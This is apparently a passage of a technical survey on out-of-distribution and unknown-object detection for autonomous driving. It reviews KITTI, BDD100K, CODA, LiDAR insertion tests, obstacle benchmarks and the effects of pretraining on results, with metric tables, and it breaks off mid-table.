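The other problem is that one of the detectors, RT-DETR, had already trained on COCO before Montoya and colleagues adapted it to VOC and BDD100K. It may have learned to draw boxes around many of the supposedly unknown classes. With feature-based scores, RT-DETR recognised about 25% of the farther objects from COCO and 15% of those from OpenImages, while Faster R-CNN recognised between 1% and 6% with the same kind of score. The 9% average for farther objects therefore depends heavily on RT-DETR, which had an unusual advantage, although its different design may also have helped.

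### Why Montoya and colleagues keep both sets of metrics

A detector can have a high AUROC even when it misses most unknown objects. With BDD100K as ID and OpenImages as OOD, a score based on an intermediate layer of Faster R-CNN had an AUROC of 0.977 and an FPR95 of 8.6%, but its unknown recall, the share of unknown objects it detected, was only 3.4%. AUROC and FPR95 are therefore not enough for choosing a warning system for a car.

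Unknown recall and precision, however, depend on complete labels. In the same test, about five out of six rejected boxes matched no labelled unknown object. Some may have been on empty background, but others may have surrounded unknown objects that nobody had labelled, and the metrics count both as errors. AUROC and FPR95 don't need those labels and count any rejected box on an OOD image as correct.

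Montoya and colleagues therefore report both sets of metrics. Across all their results, AUROC and FPR95 correlated moderately with most of the new metrics (0.56 to 0.70 in absolute value) and did not correlate with unknown precision. A high AUROC is thus some evidence that a system will find unknown objects, but it is a poor substitute for measuring this directly.

The confidence threshold also affects both sets. Researchers usually choose the value that gives the best accuracy on known classes, which removes many uncertain boxes before OOD scoring. Montoya and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold, which would keep more boxes that might contain unknown objects, but also more boxes on empty background that need to be rejected.

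Wu and colleagues instead retrained detectors on about 2,000 images of objects that resemble the known classes, treating those objects as background. For YOLO trained on BDD100K, this reduced the number of boxes on their two new OOD sets from 1,367 to 218 and lowered accuracy on known objects by about one percentage point. Adding a nearest-neighbour score reduced the number of boxes to 127, 91% below the original count.

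Their ideal number of boxes on an OOD image is zero, but a detector that achieved this would also have an unknown recall of zero. Whether suppressing the boxes is better depends on the rest of the system. If a car has another sensor that detects obstacles of any kind, a camera that labels a horse as a pedestrian mainly adds confusion, so suppressing the box is sensible. If only the camera can detect the horse, suppressing the box leaves the system no way to warn of it.

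## KITTI and what it tests

In *Vision meets Robotics*, Geiger, Lenz and colleagues describe the KITTI car, a Volkswagen station wagon with stereo cameras and a LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures the distance to surrounding surfaces. Its measurements may show objects that a camera-based detector ignores. The team recorded six hours of traffic on motorways, country roads and city streets around Karlsruhe, a mid-sized German city, all in daylight and mostly fair weather.

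KITTI's list of classes is short, and two of its labels matter for novelty. Annotators drew boxes labelled "Misc" around objects that fit no other class, such as trailers. "DontCare" marks parts of an image where they left objects unlabelled, for example because the objects were too far away for the laser scanner, and KITTI's scoring ignores boxes there. Other unlisted things, such as bike racks, have no label and count as background. KITTI therefore contains many unknown objects, but its labels rarely identify them.

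### KITTI photographs as the known data

Nitsch, Itkina and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Automotive Perception*, cut cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians out of KITTI images and trained a classifier on these patches. The whole ImageNet test set served as OOD data. During training, a second network generated images that the classifier was unsure about, and the classifier learned to give every class the same probability on them. The OOD score compares an image's logits z with the average logits μ_c of the predicted class:

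s(x) = (z · μ_c) / (‖z‖ ‖μ_c‖)

This cosine similarity depends on the proportions of the logits, not on their size. If the average logits for cars are (8, 2, 1, 1), an image with logits (4, 1, 0.5, 0.5) scores 1, and one with (4, 0, 0, 3) scores 0.84.

The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPR), once with ID images and once with OOD images as the positive class.

| Training | Score | AUPR, ID positive | AUPR, OOD positive |
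|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Maximum softmax probability | 0.621 | 0.864 |
| Ordinary | Cosine similarity | 0.813 | 0.801 |
| With generated images | Maximum softmax probability | 0.790 | 0.947 |
| With generated images | Cosine similarity | 0.899 | 0.903 |

Cosine similarity does better on one metric and worse on the other. Nitsch and colleagues suspect that contamination explains the worse result, because ImageNet contains cars and its test images have no labels that could be used to remove those cars. They did not measure the overlap.

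They also report detection accuracy, the share of correct ID-or-OOD decisions at the best possible threshold, but these figures are hard to interpret. Three different scores have exactly the same accuracy, 84.61%. This could happen if 84.61% of the test images were OOD and the best threshold rejected every image. But then any score could reach at least 84.61% by rejecting everything, and the softmax score with ordinary training reaches only 51.98%.

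A larger concern is that a detector could separate the KITTI patches from the ImageNet photographs by framing or sharpness, without recognizing new objects. The KITTI patches are close crops from one car's camera, while ImageNet's photographs come from many cameras and often show a whole scene. Testing the detector on two more sets of images would help show whether it is responding to the objects or to the camera. It should accept cars from ImageNet and reject KITTI's own "Misc" objects, cropped in the same way as the other patches.

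*Situation Monitor* (Qutub, Paulitsch and colleagues, 2024) addresses part of this problem with a runtime monitor, a component that checks a model's outputs while the model is in use. The monitor gives each image one score to detect unfamiliar situations, such as an indoor scene, rather than individual objects. A driving image from a different city and camera should pass. The paper calls such images "near-OOD", although in this report's terms they are mostly covariate-shifted ID images.

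The monitor duplicates the last layers of an object detector. Training makes the two copies agree on boxes around real objects and disagree on other boxes, and an additional "diversity" term pushes their class predictions apart. Strong disagreement about the boxes in an image then marks it as OOD. With COCO as the OOD dataset, the results were:

| ID dataset | Model | AUROC | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
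| KITTI | Ordinary detector's confidence | 0.414 | 96.1% |
| KITTI | Two copies, no diversity term | 0.924 | 15.1% |
| KITTI | Full monitor | 0.983 | 10.3% |
| BDD100K | Ordinary detector's confidence | 0.253 | 99.8% |
| BDD100K | Full monitor | 0.996 | 1.2% |

The last column gives the share of driving images that the monitor flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of COCO images, so it differs from the FPR95 used elsewhere in this report. The ordinary detector is also a weak baseline, since reversing its score would raise its AUROC from 0.253 to 0.747.

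COCO contains street photographs with cars and people, and the benchmark counts these as OOD too. The shape of the images may also help the monitor. KITTI frames are more than three times as wide as they are tall, so fitting them into the model's 416 × 416 input either squeezes the cars or leaves blank bands. The monitor's scores for three other driving datasets, BDD100K, Cityscapes and Lyft, overlap with those for KITTI, which is some evidence that it isn't just detecting the camera or the image shape. But Qutub and colleagues show the overlap only with histograms, and they did not test an unknown object, such as a cow, on an ordinary road.

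A KITTI monitor can also work without OOD images. In *Monitoring Object Detection Abnormalities via Data-Label and Post-Algorithm Abstractions*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2021) divide the image into regions and record where each class appears in the training labels over consecutive frames, and at what sizes. If the training data never had a pedestrian in the upper left region, the monitor flags any pedestrian the detector reports there. A separate check tracks objects without regard to class and flags a "car" that becomes a "van" in the next frame. Chen and colleagues report that the monitors filtered problematic predictions with a success rate of 84%, at about 20 frames per second. Both checks flag implausible outputs whatever the cause, but they would miss an unknown object that the detector consistently labels as a pedestrian, at a normal size and on the pavement.

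### Unknown objects inserted into laser scans

A LiDAR scan is a cloud of points, each with a position in space and an intensity, the strength of the reflected light. The points thin out with distance. If neighbouring beams are 0.4° apart, their points are about 7 cm apart on a surface 10 metres away and about 28 cm apart at 40 metres. A signboard 1.4 metres tall gets about 20 rows of points at 10 metres but only five at 40.

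In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection*, Huang, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) trained PointPillars, a detector that draws three-dimensional boxes, on 3,712 KITTI scans. It learned to find cars, pedestrians and cyclists, but it made confident mistakes, such as labelling a bike rack as a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.86. To test whether OOD scores catch such mistakes, the researchers collected the points of unknown objects from four sources:

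- CARLA, a driving simulator.
- KITTI objects that the three-class task ignores.
- KITTI background objects that the detector had mistaken for pedestrians, such as potted plants and traffic signs.
- Waymo, another driving dataset, whose "vehicle" class includes scooters and excavators.

They adjusted the intensities to resemble KITTI's and added each object's points to a KITTI scan. To keep the point density realistic, they placed each object at its original distance from the scanner, but in a random direction. They kept an insertion only if it overlapped no other object, the detector's other predictions stayed the same, and the detector gave it a box with a confidence above 0.3. Like other tests that score only the boxes, this test therefore leaves out every object the detector misses.

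Huang and colleagues adapted several scores from image classification. One of them, a normalizing flow, estimates probability density as Glow does, but from the detector's features instead of pixels. Another, mutual information, measures how much the predictions vary when the researchers randomly switch off parts of the network. These are the AUROCs, averaged over three repetitions:

| Score | All | CARLA | KITTI, ignored | KITTI, mistaken | Waymo |
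|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.900 | 0.960 | 0.956 | 0.828 | 0.832 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.838 | 0.883 | 0.863 | 0.725 | 0.883 |
| Normalizing flow | 0.903 | 0.936 | 0.858 | 0.917 | 0.854 |
| One-class SVM | 0.654 | 0.665 | 0.670 | 0.632 | 0.647 |
| Mutual information | 0.605 | 0.450 | 0.521 | 0.706 | 0.675 |

The softmax score and the flow perform almost equally overall, though the flow has the lower FPR95 (26.7% against 33.8%). No score is best on every kind of object, so the best score would change on a benchmark with a different mixture. The softmax score performs poorly on the mistaken objects because the detector tends to be confident about them.

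A more basic objection is that the scans may reveal which objects were inserted. A laser beam stops at the first surface it hits, so a real signboard one metre wide and 10 metres away hides a strip two metres wide on a wall 20 metres away. If researchers merely add the signboard's points, the wall behind it stays complete. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection* (Kösel, Schreiber and colleagues, 2024) points out that a detector could rely on these missing shadows and on differences in intensity instead of the object itself.

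Huang and colleagues left the shadows out deliberately. They argue that the detector was already trained on such insertions, because its training data included known objects pasted into scans in the same way. This makes a missing shadow less likely to disturb the detector, but in the test every inserted object is OOD and the original cars and pedestrians are ID, so a missing shadow still correlates with the OOD label. A simple control would be to insert known cars by the same procedure and check that their scores stay high.

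It is unclear from the results how much this matters. The Mahalanobis distance does best on objects from CARLA and Waymo, as one would expect if it were sensitive to another scanner's point pattern. The softmax score and the flow don't do better on these objects.

Kösel and colleagues avoid inserting objects at test time by using nuScenes, a larger driving dataset, and treating its rare classes as OOD. The unknown objects therefore have real shadows, intensities and positions. Their method still trains on artificial unknowns, made by scaling known objects by a different factor along each axis. This is less of a problem than inserting objects at test time, because a detector that only learned to recognize the distortion would gain nothing on the undistorted test objects.

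Other researchers have tried to make insertion more realistic. *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) introduces test sets built from 6,019 nuScenes scans and 500 scans from SemanticPOSS, another driving dataset, with computer models of objects inserted into some of them. The insertion procedure fits the objects' points to the scanner's beams and adjusts their intensity. The fitting matters because the two scanners have 32 and 40 beams, so the same object should produce a different pattern in each. In one version, about 40% of the scans contain a single unknown object, always on the road. In the other, about 60% contain unknown objects, some of them on pavements or in parking areas. The remaining scans can be used to measure how often a detector raises an alarm when no unknown object is present.

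### Rare objects from real driving

Researchers can also use KITTI's "Misc" label to find unusual objects that were really in the scene. For *CODA*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) examined these objects by hand and kept the 399, across 309 scenes, that blocked the car's path or were about to. They added 134 scenes from nuScenes and 1,057 from ONCE, a Chinese dataset of a million scenes, bringing the total to 1,500 scenes and 5,937 objects. Over 90% of the objects belong to novel classes, such as dogs, pushchairs and traffic cones, and the rest are unusual examples of common classes.

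CODA measures whether a detector draws boxes around these objects, regardless of how it labels them. Its metric is average recall, the share of objects with a matching box, averaged over ten overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. An object with a box overlap of 0.72 counts as found at five of the ten thresholds. Li and colleagues don't use precision because CODA labels only the difficult objects, so a correct box around an ordinary car would count as an error.

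| Detector | Training data | Recall on its own dataset | Recall on CODA | CODA, novel classes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | BDD100K | 40.4% | 12.8% | 9.7% |
| Faster R-CNN | BDD100K | 40.7% | 10.7% | 7.2% |
| Sparse R-CNN | Waymo | 49.8% | 10.1% | 7.6% |
| Faster R-CNN | SODA10M | 46.9% | 6.8% | – |
| ORE | SODA10M | 59.7% | 8.3% | 3.4% |

The best detector's recall is 12.8%, and it finds only 23.2% of the objects at the most lenient overlap threshold. ORE, which can label objects as "unknown", does little better than an ordinary detector trained on the same data, even though the researchers used CODA itself to fit the part of ORE that separates known from unknown objects.

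Novelty causes only part of the drop. RetinaNet's recall on CODA's common classes is also low, at 27.5%, since these are unusual examples from unfamiliar places. CODA counts a class as novel if it is outside the six classes of SODA10M, a Chinese driving dataset, so BDD100K detectors had trained on some of the novel classes, which probably contributes to their lead.

An automatic pipeline selected the ONCE scenes, which supply about three quarters of the objects. It grouped laser points into objects, removed the background and then discarded anything that an existing detector classified as a common object. This last step also removed unknown objects that the detector misclassified as cars, so the ONCE part is weighted towards objects that detectors miss, and RetinaNet's recall there is only 10.2%.

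The KITTI part doesn't have this bias because people chose its objects from the labels. It is small, with six classes, but it allows a fair test of the pipeline. At a required overlap of 0.5, the pipeline found 44.9% of the large objects and a Faster R-CNN found 8.3%. At 0.3, the figures rose to 63.9% and 28.8%, so the Faster R-CNN had boxed part of many objects without fitting the box well. The comparison favours the pipeline because it uses laser points as well as the image. But a car with a laser scanner has those points too, and solid objects return laser light even if no model has been trained to recognise them.

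### Conditions and places that KITTI lacks

KITTI can't be used to test whether a detector accepts a familiar car at night, in heavy rain or in another country. Its successor, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *KITTI-360 Dataset* (2020), has more than 320,000 images and 100,000 laser scans, but it has the same regional limit because they also come from the suburbs of Karlsruhe.

CODA covers three countries, but only 9% of its scenes (about 135) are at night and 4% (about 60) are rainy. These are too few to compare many kinds of object under each condition.

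Recent LiDAR work increasingly uses other datasets, such as nuScenes and SemanticPOSS, but KITTI's scans remain in use through SemanticKITTI, which labels every laser point by class. In *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026) test on SemanticKITTI and on STU, a newer benchmark. Their method corrects OOD scores for the large differences in how often each class occurs. On STU it reached an average precision of 61.31% over individual points, more than ten times the previous best.

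## BDD100K and what it tests

BDD100K includes images taken at night and in rain and snow, which KITTI lacks. Its videos come from more than 50,000 rides in New York, the San Francisco Bay Area and other parts of the United States. Yu and colleagues labelled each image with the weather, the type of scene and the time of day. They also drew boxes around objects and labelled the individual pixels in 10,000 images.

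Researchers can use these labels to hold out a condition, such as night, which produces a covariate shift, or a class, such as motorcycles, which produces a semantic shift. A detector should therefore behave differently in the two tests.

### Splits by weather and time of day

The usual way to hold out a condition is to train on clear daytime images and treat night, rain or snow as OOD. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026) counts the images available for such splits:

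| Weather | Day, training | Night, training | Day, validation | Night, validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 12,454 | 22,884 | 1,764 | 3,274 |
| Snowy | 2,862 | 2,249 | 422 | 273 |
| Rainy | 2,522 | 2,208 | 396 | 286 |
| Foggy | 48 | 67 | 5 | 7 |

About 47% of the rainy training images in the table show night scenes, so testing clear days against all rainy images would largely test day against night. Comparing clear days with rainy days avoids this problem but leaves only 396 rainy validation images, so the margin of error on the FPR95 can reach 5 points. Fog cannot be tested usefully because there are only five foggy daytime images, and each would change the result by 20 points.

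The labels are also coarse. They don't record how heavy the rain or snow is, and *A-BDD* (2024) reports that the bad-weather images are often hard to tell from fair-weather ones. Some "rainy" images show only small puddles, and the line between "clear" and "overcast" seems somewhat arbitrary. Yu and colleagues' image classifier averaged only 50% to 60% accuracy on the weather and scene labels.

Weak labels affect a score in the same way as contamination. If 30% of the rainy images look just like clear ones, a detector that flags every image with visible rain still accepts 95% of that 30%, so its FPR95 is about 29%.

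### When an alarm at night is useful

A detector may raise an alarm for a car at night even though the class is familiar. The alarm is an error if the model recognises cars as reliably at night as by day, but a useful warning if it often misses them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) explains that after an alarm, a human operator might intervene or the system might switch to a safe fallback with reduced performance. Either response is a needless disruption if the model was working well.

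*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) gives the usual reason for such alarms, which is that networks tend to do well on data like their training data and worse on other data. Researchers can use BDD100K to check whether this holds for a particular model. In *Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation* (2026), an object detector trained on daytime images had an average precision of 0.526 by day and 0.354 at night, a drop of about a third. Adding night images to the training data raised the night figure to 0.411 and lowered the day figure only slightly, to 0.517.

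Yu and colleagues found a similar benefit from mixed training. A detector trained on 30,000 randomly chosen images scored 26.0 on non-daytime images, slightly better than the 25.3 scored by the detector trained only on non-daytime images.

*WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for distribution shifts, found no harm from darkness when it tested a model that lists the kinds of object in an image without locating them. After training on BDD100K's ordinary mixture of day and night, the model did slightly better on non-daytime images than on mixed ones. This doesn't contradict the other results, because listing objects is a different task from drawing boxes, but it does show that the time of day alone is a poor guide to whether a model will fail.

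Whether night is OOD also depends on the training set. About half of BDD100K's training images were not taken in daytime, so night is in-distribution for any model trained on the full set.

A monitor can score perfectly on a day-against-night test and still be poor at detecting a model's failures. Suppose that a model trained by day fails on 200 of 1,000 day images and 400 of 1,000 night images. A monitor that flags every night image and no day image separates the two conditions perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. But 600 of its 1,000 alarms are unnecessary, and it misses 200 of the 600 failures. Its AUROC for detecting failures is only 0.62.

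A monitor can instead learn to predict failures directly. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) does this with BDD100K's condition labels and measurements of each image's brightness, clarity and contrast. One of its example failures occurred on a highway on a clear day, in an image that was neither blurry nor low in contrast, so a weather alarm would have missed it.

Several studies use condition splits only to measure how well object detectors perform when conditions change. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) trains on clear or daytime BDD100K images and tests on rain, snow and night. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) trains on clear daytime images and tests on ACDC, a different driving dataset that also has fog. ACDC was recorded in different places with different cameras, so a drop in accuracy on it is not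 necessarily due to the weather.

Other researchers want a single monitor to flag both changed conditions and new objects, as in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025). A single monitor is convenient, but the right response may depend on which of the two caused the alarm. A car can sensibly slow down in fog, but it may need to brake for an unknown object in its lane or steer around it.

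### Holding out motorcycles, trains and bicycles

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, used BDD100K's pixel labels to build BDD-Anomaly, a test of new classes. They treated motorcycles, trains and bicycles as unknown and moved every image containing one into the test set, which left 6,280 images for training, 910 for validation and 810 for testing. Object detectors often train on unknown objects as unlabelled background, but removing whole images from the training set prevented that here.

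The model in this test is a segmentation network, which assigns a class to every pixel. With three of the 18 classes held out, it has 15 logits per pixel. The detector that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, MaxLogit, uses the largest one as the OOD score:

s(i) = max over k of z_k(i)

Here z_k(i) is the logit of class k at pixel i. The softmax score is less reliable at the edges of objects, where two known classes can have similar logits. Suppose a pixel between road and pavement has logits of 8 for both classes and 0 for the rest, while a pixel on a motorcycle has a logit of 4 for "car" and 0 for the rest. The top softmax probability is 0.50 at the edge and 0.80 on the motorcycle, so the edge looks more unusual. The largest logit is 8 at the edge and 4 on the motorcycle, so using the largest logit as the score correctly ranks the motorcycle as more unusual.

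The table gives the results on BDD-Anomaly. The false alarm rate is the share of in-distribution (ID) pixels that a detector flags when it catches 95% of the anomalous ones. Hendrycks and colleagues call this FPR95, but they set the threshold using the anomalous pixels instead of the ID ones.

| Score | AUROC | False alarms | AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.877 | 24.5% | 3.7% |
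| Probability of the background class | 0.697 | 40.1% | 1.1% |
| Variation when parts of the network are switched off | 0.908 | 16.6% | 4.3% |
| Autoencoder's reconstruction error | 0.640 | 74.1% | 0.7% |
| MaxLogit | 0.926 | 14.0% | 5.4% |

MaxLogit is best on all three metrics, but its AUPR is still very low because anomalous pixels are rare. They make up 0.83% of a test image on average, or about 7,600 of its 921,600 pixels. At the threshold in the table, MaxLogit would flag about 7,300 of these and about 128,000 ordinary pixels, so only about one flagged pixel in 19 would be anomalous. Random guessing would give an AUPR of about 0.8%, so by this metric the autoencoder does no better than chance.

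BDD-Anomaly's advantage is that its unknown objects really were in the scene, with natural light and shadows. The survey *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023) points out that they also appear in varied weather and at different times of day. But any practical driving system would learn to recognise a motorcycle, which is unknown here only because the researchers removed it from the training data. A detector that detects motorcycles as unknown may still miss a mattress that has fallen off a truck.

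The split may also make some ordinary pixels unfamiliar. BDD100K has a separate class for riders, who mostly appear on bicycles and motorcycles, so removing images of those vehicles from training presumably removed most riders too. Only the vehicles count as anomalous, so if a detector also flags the rider, those pixels count as false alarms.

Hendrycks and colleagues added a simulated dataset, StreetHazards, to cover stranger objects. Its 1,500 test images contain 250 object models, including kangaroos, bathtubs and helicopters, and the simulator renders each with suitable lighting. On StreetHazards, MaxLogit had an AUROC of 0.893 and a false alarm rate of 26.5%, both worse than on BDD-Anomaly.

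### Learning from video and testing on other roads

BDD100K's videos also contain many objects without box labels, such as billboards, traffic cones and street lights. *Unknown-Aware Object Detection* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents STUD, a method that uses these objects for training. Its training set had about 273,000 frames and eight known classes, including motorcycles and bicycles.

For each known object i in a frame, STUD looks at candidate regions j in three nearby frames. It keeps only those with middling energy scores, since the others are likely to be known objects or plain background. It then mixes their features h_j into one artificial unknown object:

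o_i = Σ_j α_ij h_j

α_ij = exp(d_ij) / Σ_k exp(d_ik)

Here d_ij is the squared distance between the encoded features of known object i and region j, so the regions least like the object get the most weight. With three regions at squared distances of 1, 2 and 4, the weights are 0.04, 0.11 and 0.84. The object detector then learns to give high OOD scores to real known objects and low scores to these mixtures.

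At test time, the detector works on single images. Du and colleagues tested it on 1,914 images from COCO and 2,100 from nuImages, another driving dataset, after removing images with known classes. They scored only the boxes the detector drew. Each cell gives the FPR95, then the AUROC.

| Method | COCO | nuImages |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 90.1%, 0.663 | 94.0%, 0.592 |
| Energy score | 78.4%, 0.738 | 86.0%, 0.671 |
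| Mahalanobis distance | 63.1%, 0.800 | 79.0%, 0.689 |
| CSI | 69.4%, 0.809 | 80.1%, 0.726 |
| STUD | 52.2%, 0.857 | 77.6%, 0.757 |

Every method does worse on nuImages than on everyday photographs. STUD, for example, accepts about half of the wrong boxes on the photographs but more than three quarters of those on nuImages. This is probably because an unknown object on a road has the same surroundings as the known ones, so the scene gives a detector less help in telling them apart. Contamination may also contribute, since few images in a driving dataset contain no cars or pedestrians, and a distant car that the researchers overlooked would count as an unknown object.

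STUD's advantage also shrinks on nuImages. Its FPR95 is 11 points lower than that of the Mahalanobis distance on COCO but only 1.5 points lower on nuImages, where it varied by 3 points between training runs. The nuImages result also depends heavily on the weight of the additional training term. Du and colleagues tried five weights, and all except the chosen 0.05 gave an FPR95 between 84% and 86%, worse than the Mahalanobis distance. The AUROC remained higher with all five, so STUD does seem to improve the ranking of boxes, but not reliably at the threshold used for FPR95.

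Using video to make the artificial unknowns improves detection modestly. When Du and colleagues instead made them by adding random noise to known objects, the AUROC was 0.836 on COCO and 0.715 on nuImages, about 2 and 4 points below STUD's.

Later methods have made large gains on everyday photographs. With BDD100K as ID, *RUNA* (2025), which uses CLIP, reports an FPR95 of 16.9% on COCO and 10.0% on OpenImages. The same figures may not hold for unfamiliar objects in traffic, given the gap between COCO and nuImages in STUD's results.

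### Real obstacles on the road

Other benchmarks use objects that are unexpected on a road. Lost and Found contains real street scenes with small hazards, photographed to match Cityscapes, a German driving dataset. Hendrycks and colleagues note that its anomalies fill only 0.11% of an image on average, about an eighth of the share in BDD-Anomaly. They also criticise its lack of variety. The images come from one city and contain 35 different objects, only nine of which are completely new at test time, because methods may train on many of the others.

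Fishyscapes contains both real and artificial anomalies. Its real part uses images from Lost and Found, with 1,203 in the test set, according to *Probing Contextual Diversity for Dense Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022). Its builders made the artificial part by pasting objects into street scenes. Hendrycks and colleagues object that the lighting and orientation of pasted objects often don't match the scene, so a detector could find them from signs of editing.

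Fishyscapes and SegmentMeIfYouCan, another benchmark for road scenes, test methods that give every pixel a score. Metrics computed over pixels can give small obstacles almost no weight. If a sofa covers 9,900 pixels and a brick covers 100, a detector that finds the whole sofa and misses the brick has caught 99% of the anomalous pixels. SegmentMeIfYouCan also reports metrics for connected regions of anomalous pixels, so that small obstacles count too. OoDIS, a newer benchmark, requires methods to locate each object separately. Unlike the tests with COCO and nuImages, it includes obstacles that an object detector never boxes.

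*Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues, 2026) presents SynOE-OD, a method that uses an image generator to put unusual objects into driving scenes. A second model, Grounding DINO, checks that the object appeared and draws a box around it. An object detector then trains on these images with one extra class for everything unknown, so it learns to box strange objects instead of treating them as background.

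They compared it with VOS and an ordinary detector, all trained on nuImages. For the ordinary detector, any box around an obstacle counted as a success, whatever class it predicted. Each cell gives the share of obstacles found, then the number of wrong boxes.

| Method | RoadObstacle | RoadAnomaly | Lost and Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary detector | 25.5%, 144 | 60.9%, 6,772 | 28.7%, 3,932 |
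| VOS | 2.9%, 17 | 39.8%, 2,359 | 17.3%, 921 |
| SynOE-OD | 85.2%, 471 | 57.3%, 1,222 | 64.6%, 2,565 |

VOS found only 16 of the 557 obstacles in RoadObstacle. Its training improves the scores of boxes but doesn't teach the detector to draw boxes around new things. RoadAnomaly's images, by contrast, come from the web and often show large or crowded anomalies, such as a flock of sheep. The ordinary detector found slightly more of these anomalies than SynOE-OD but drew more than five times as many wrong boxes.

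A version of SynOE-OD built on Grounding DINO also reached an average precision of 55.6% on RoadObstacle, 29.4% on RoadAnomaly and 39.2% on Fishyscapes. The best earlier method, which searches for objects described in text, scored 48.5%, 22.7% and 22.7%. On known objects, the version in the table had a slightly lower average precision than the ordinary detector, at 40.6% compared with 42.2%.

SynOE-OD may have been trained on some of the same kinds of object that it was later tested on. Ilyas and colleagues asked ChatGPT to list things that are unusual in a street, and the list included animals and household items.

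The obstacle benchmarks focus on scenes that contain obstacles, but a car may drive for hours without meeting one. SynOE-OD drew about one wrong box for every obstacle it found in RoadObstacle, and about two for every obstacle it found in Lost and Found. BDD100K's ordinary images could help measure how often such a detector raises false alarms by day, at night or in rain, but someone would first have to label the unknown objects in them.

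## Which images are still unseen by a pretrained model

Developers now rarely train vision models from random weights. They usually take a network pretrained on a large general image collection and fine-tune it, which means training it further on the classes they need. One such collection is ImageNet-21K, which has about 21,000 classes and contains ImageNet-1K. Another is the set of 400 million captioned web images used to train CLIP. A model pretrained on either collection has almost certainly trained on pictures of dogs and trucks, even if a benchmark built from CIFAR-10 treats those classes as unknown.

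With ImageNet, test sets and pretraining data can share images as well as classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues list several OOD sets for ImageNet-1K, including ImageNet-O, whose images come from the rest of ImageNet-21K. *Which models are innately best at uncertainty estimation?* (2022) also builds its tests from ImageNet-21K. It removes the ImageNet-1K classes, their broader and narrower terms, and classes with too few images, which leaves 12,563 possible OOD classes. A network pretrained on ImageNet-21K may have trained on all of these images, with their labels.

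"Unknown" therefore means only that a class is missing from the list of ID labels. Papers don't always distinguish models trained only on the ID data from models pretrained on other images. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) describes all three models in its CIFAR-100 tests as pretrained, although one is a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-100 alone and the other two are transformers that start from ImageNet weights.

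### The jump on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10

The turning point came in 2021, when the best published AUROC for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 was about 0.85. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, took a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21K, fine-tuned it on CIFAR-100 and applied the ordinary Mahalanobis distance. The AUROC rose to 0.96. These are their results for several pretrained networks:

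| Network, fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 | Accuracy | Maximum softmax probability | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller ResNet | 87.0% | 0.812 | 0.817 |
| Larger ResNet | 91.6% | 0.837 | 0.901 |
| ViT, pretrained without labels | 89.0% | 0.813 | 0.888 |
| ViT, fine-tuning stopped early | 88.7% | 0.888 | 0.931 |
| ViT | 91.0% | 0.919 | 0.955 |
| ViT combined with a ResNet | 91.7% | 0.921 | 0.962 |

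Pretraining on the unknown classes is not enough to beat the previous record, since the smaller ResNet was also pretrained on ImageNet-21K and still fell short.

Labels during pretraining seem to help. The ViT pretrained with labels but stopped early has an AUROC 4 points higher than the one pretrained without labels, although the two are about equally accurate on CIFAR-100. Perhaps a network that learned the class "horse" in pretraining can still distinguish horses from CIFAR-100's cattle after fine-tuning. Or perhaps labels produce better features for all images, including those of classes the network was never trained on. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

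In a second experiment, Fort and colleagues kept the unknown classes out of pretraining. They used the DNA benchmark of Ren and colleagues, in which the unknown test classes are bacteria discovered after 2016. They pretrained a transformer on unlabelled sequences from the known classes and from other bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose from 0.648 with a convolutional network to 0.775 with the transformer. The architecture changed too, so pretraining may not account for the whole gain, but the gain can't come from prior exposure to the unknown classes.

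Results on the CIFAR pair are still higher with large-scale pretraining than without it. *RankOOD* (2025) lists 0.791 for the energy score in its comparison, well below what Fort and colleagues reported with a pretrained model in 2021.

### Giving a detector the names of unknown classes

CLIP makes it possible to build a detector without any ID training images. It has one encoder for images, I, and one for text, T, and it learned to give an image and its caption similar features. The user supplies the K known classes as phrases such as "a photo of a dog". Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025), in *Mysteries of the Deep*, describe the standard score, Maximum Concept Matching (MCM):

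s(x) = max over k of exp(cos(I(x), T(y_k))/τ) / Σ_j exp(cos(I(x), T(y_j))/τ)

Here cos is the cosine similarity between the image and a class name, and τ controls how sharply the score favours the best match. The score is the maximum softmax probability with similarities in place of logits. It has the same weakness, because it measures only how well the best-matching name fits the image relative to the other known names.

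Suppose the known classes are "wolf" and "bus", and the image shows a dog. If its similarities, after division by τ, are 6 for "wolf" and 1 for "bus", the score is 0.99 and the detector accepts the image. Fort and colleagues add the names of the unknown classes to the list and use the total probability of the known names as the score. If "dog" has a similarity of 9 after the same division, that total is 0.05 and the detector rejects the image.

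| Known | Unknown | AUROC, known names only | AUROC, with unknown names |
|---|---|---|---|
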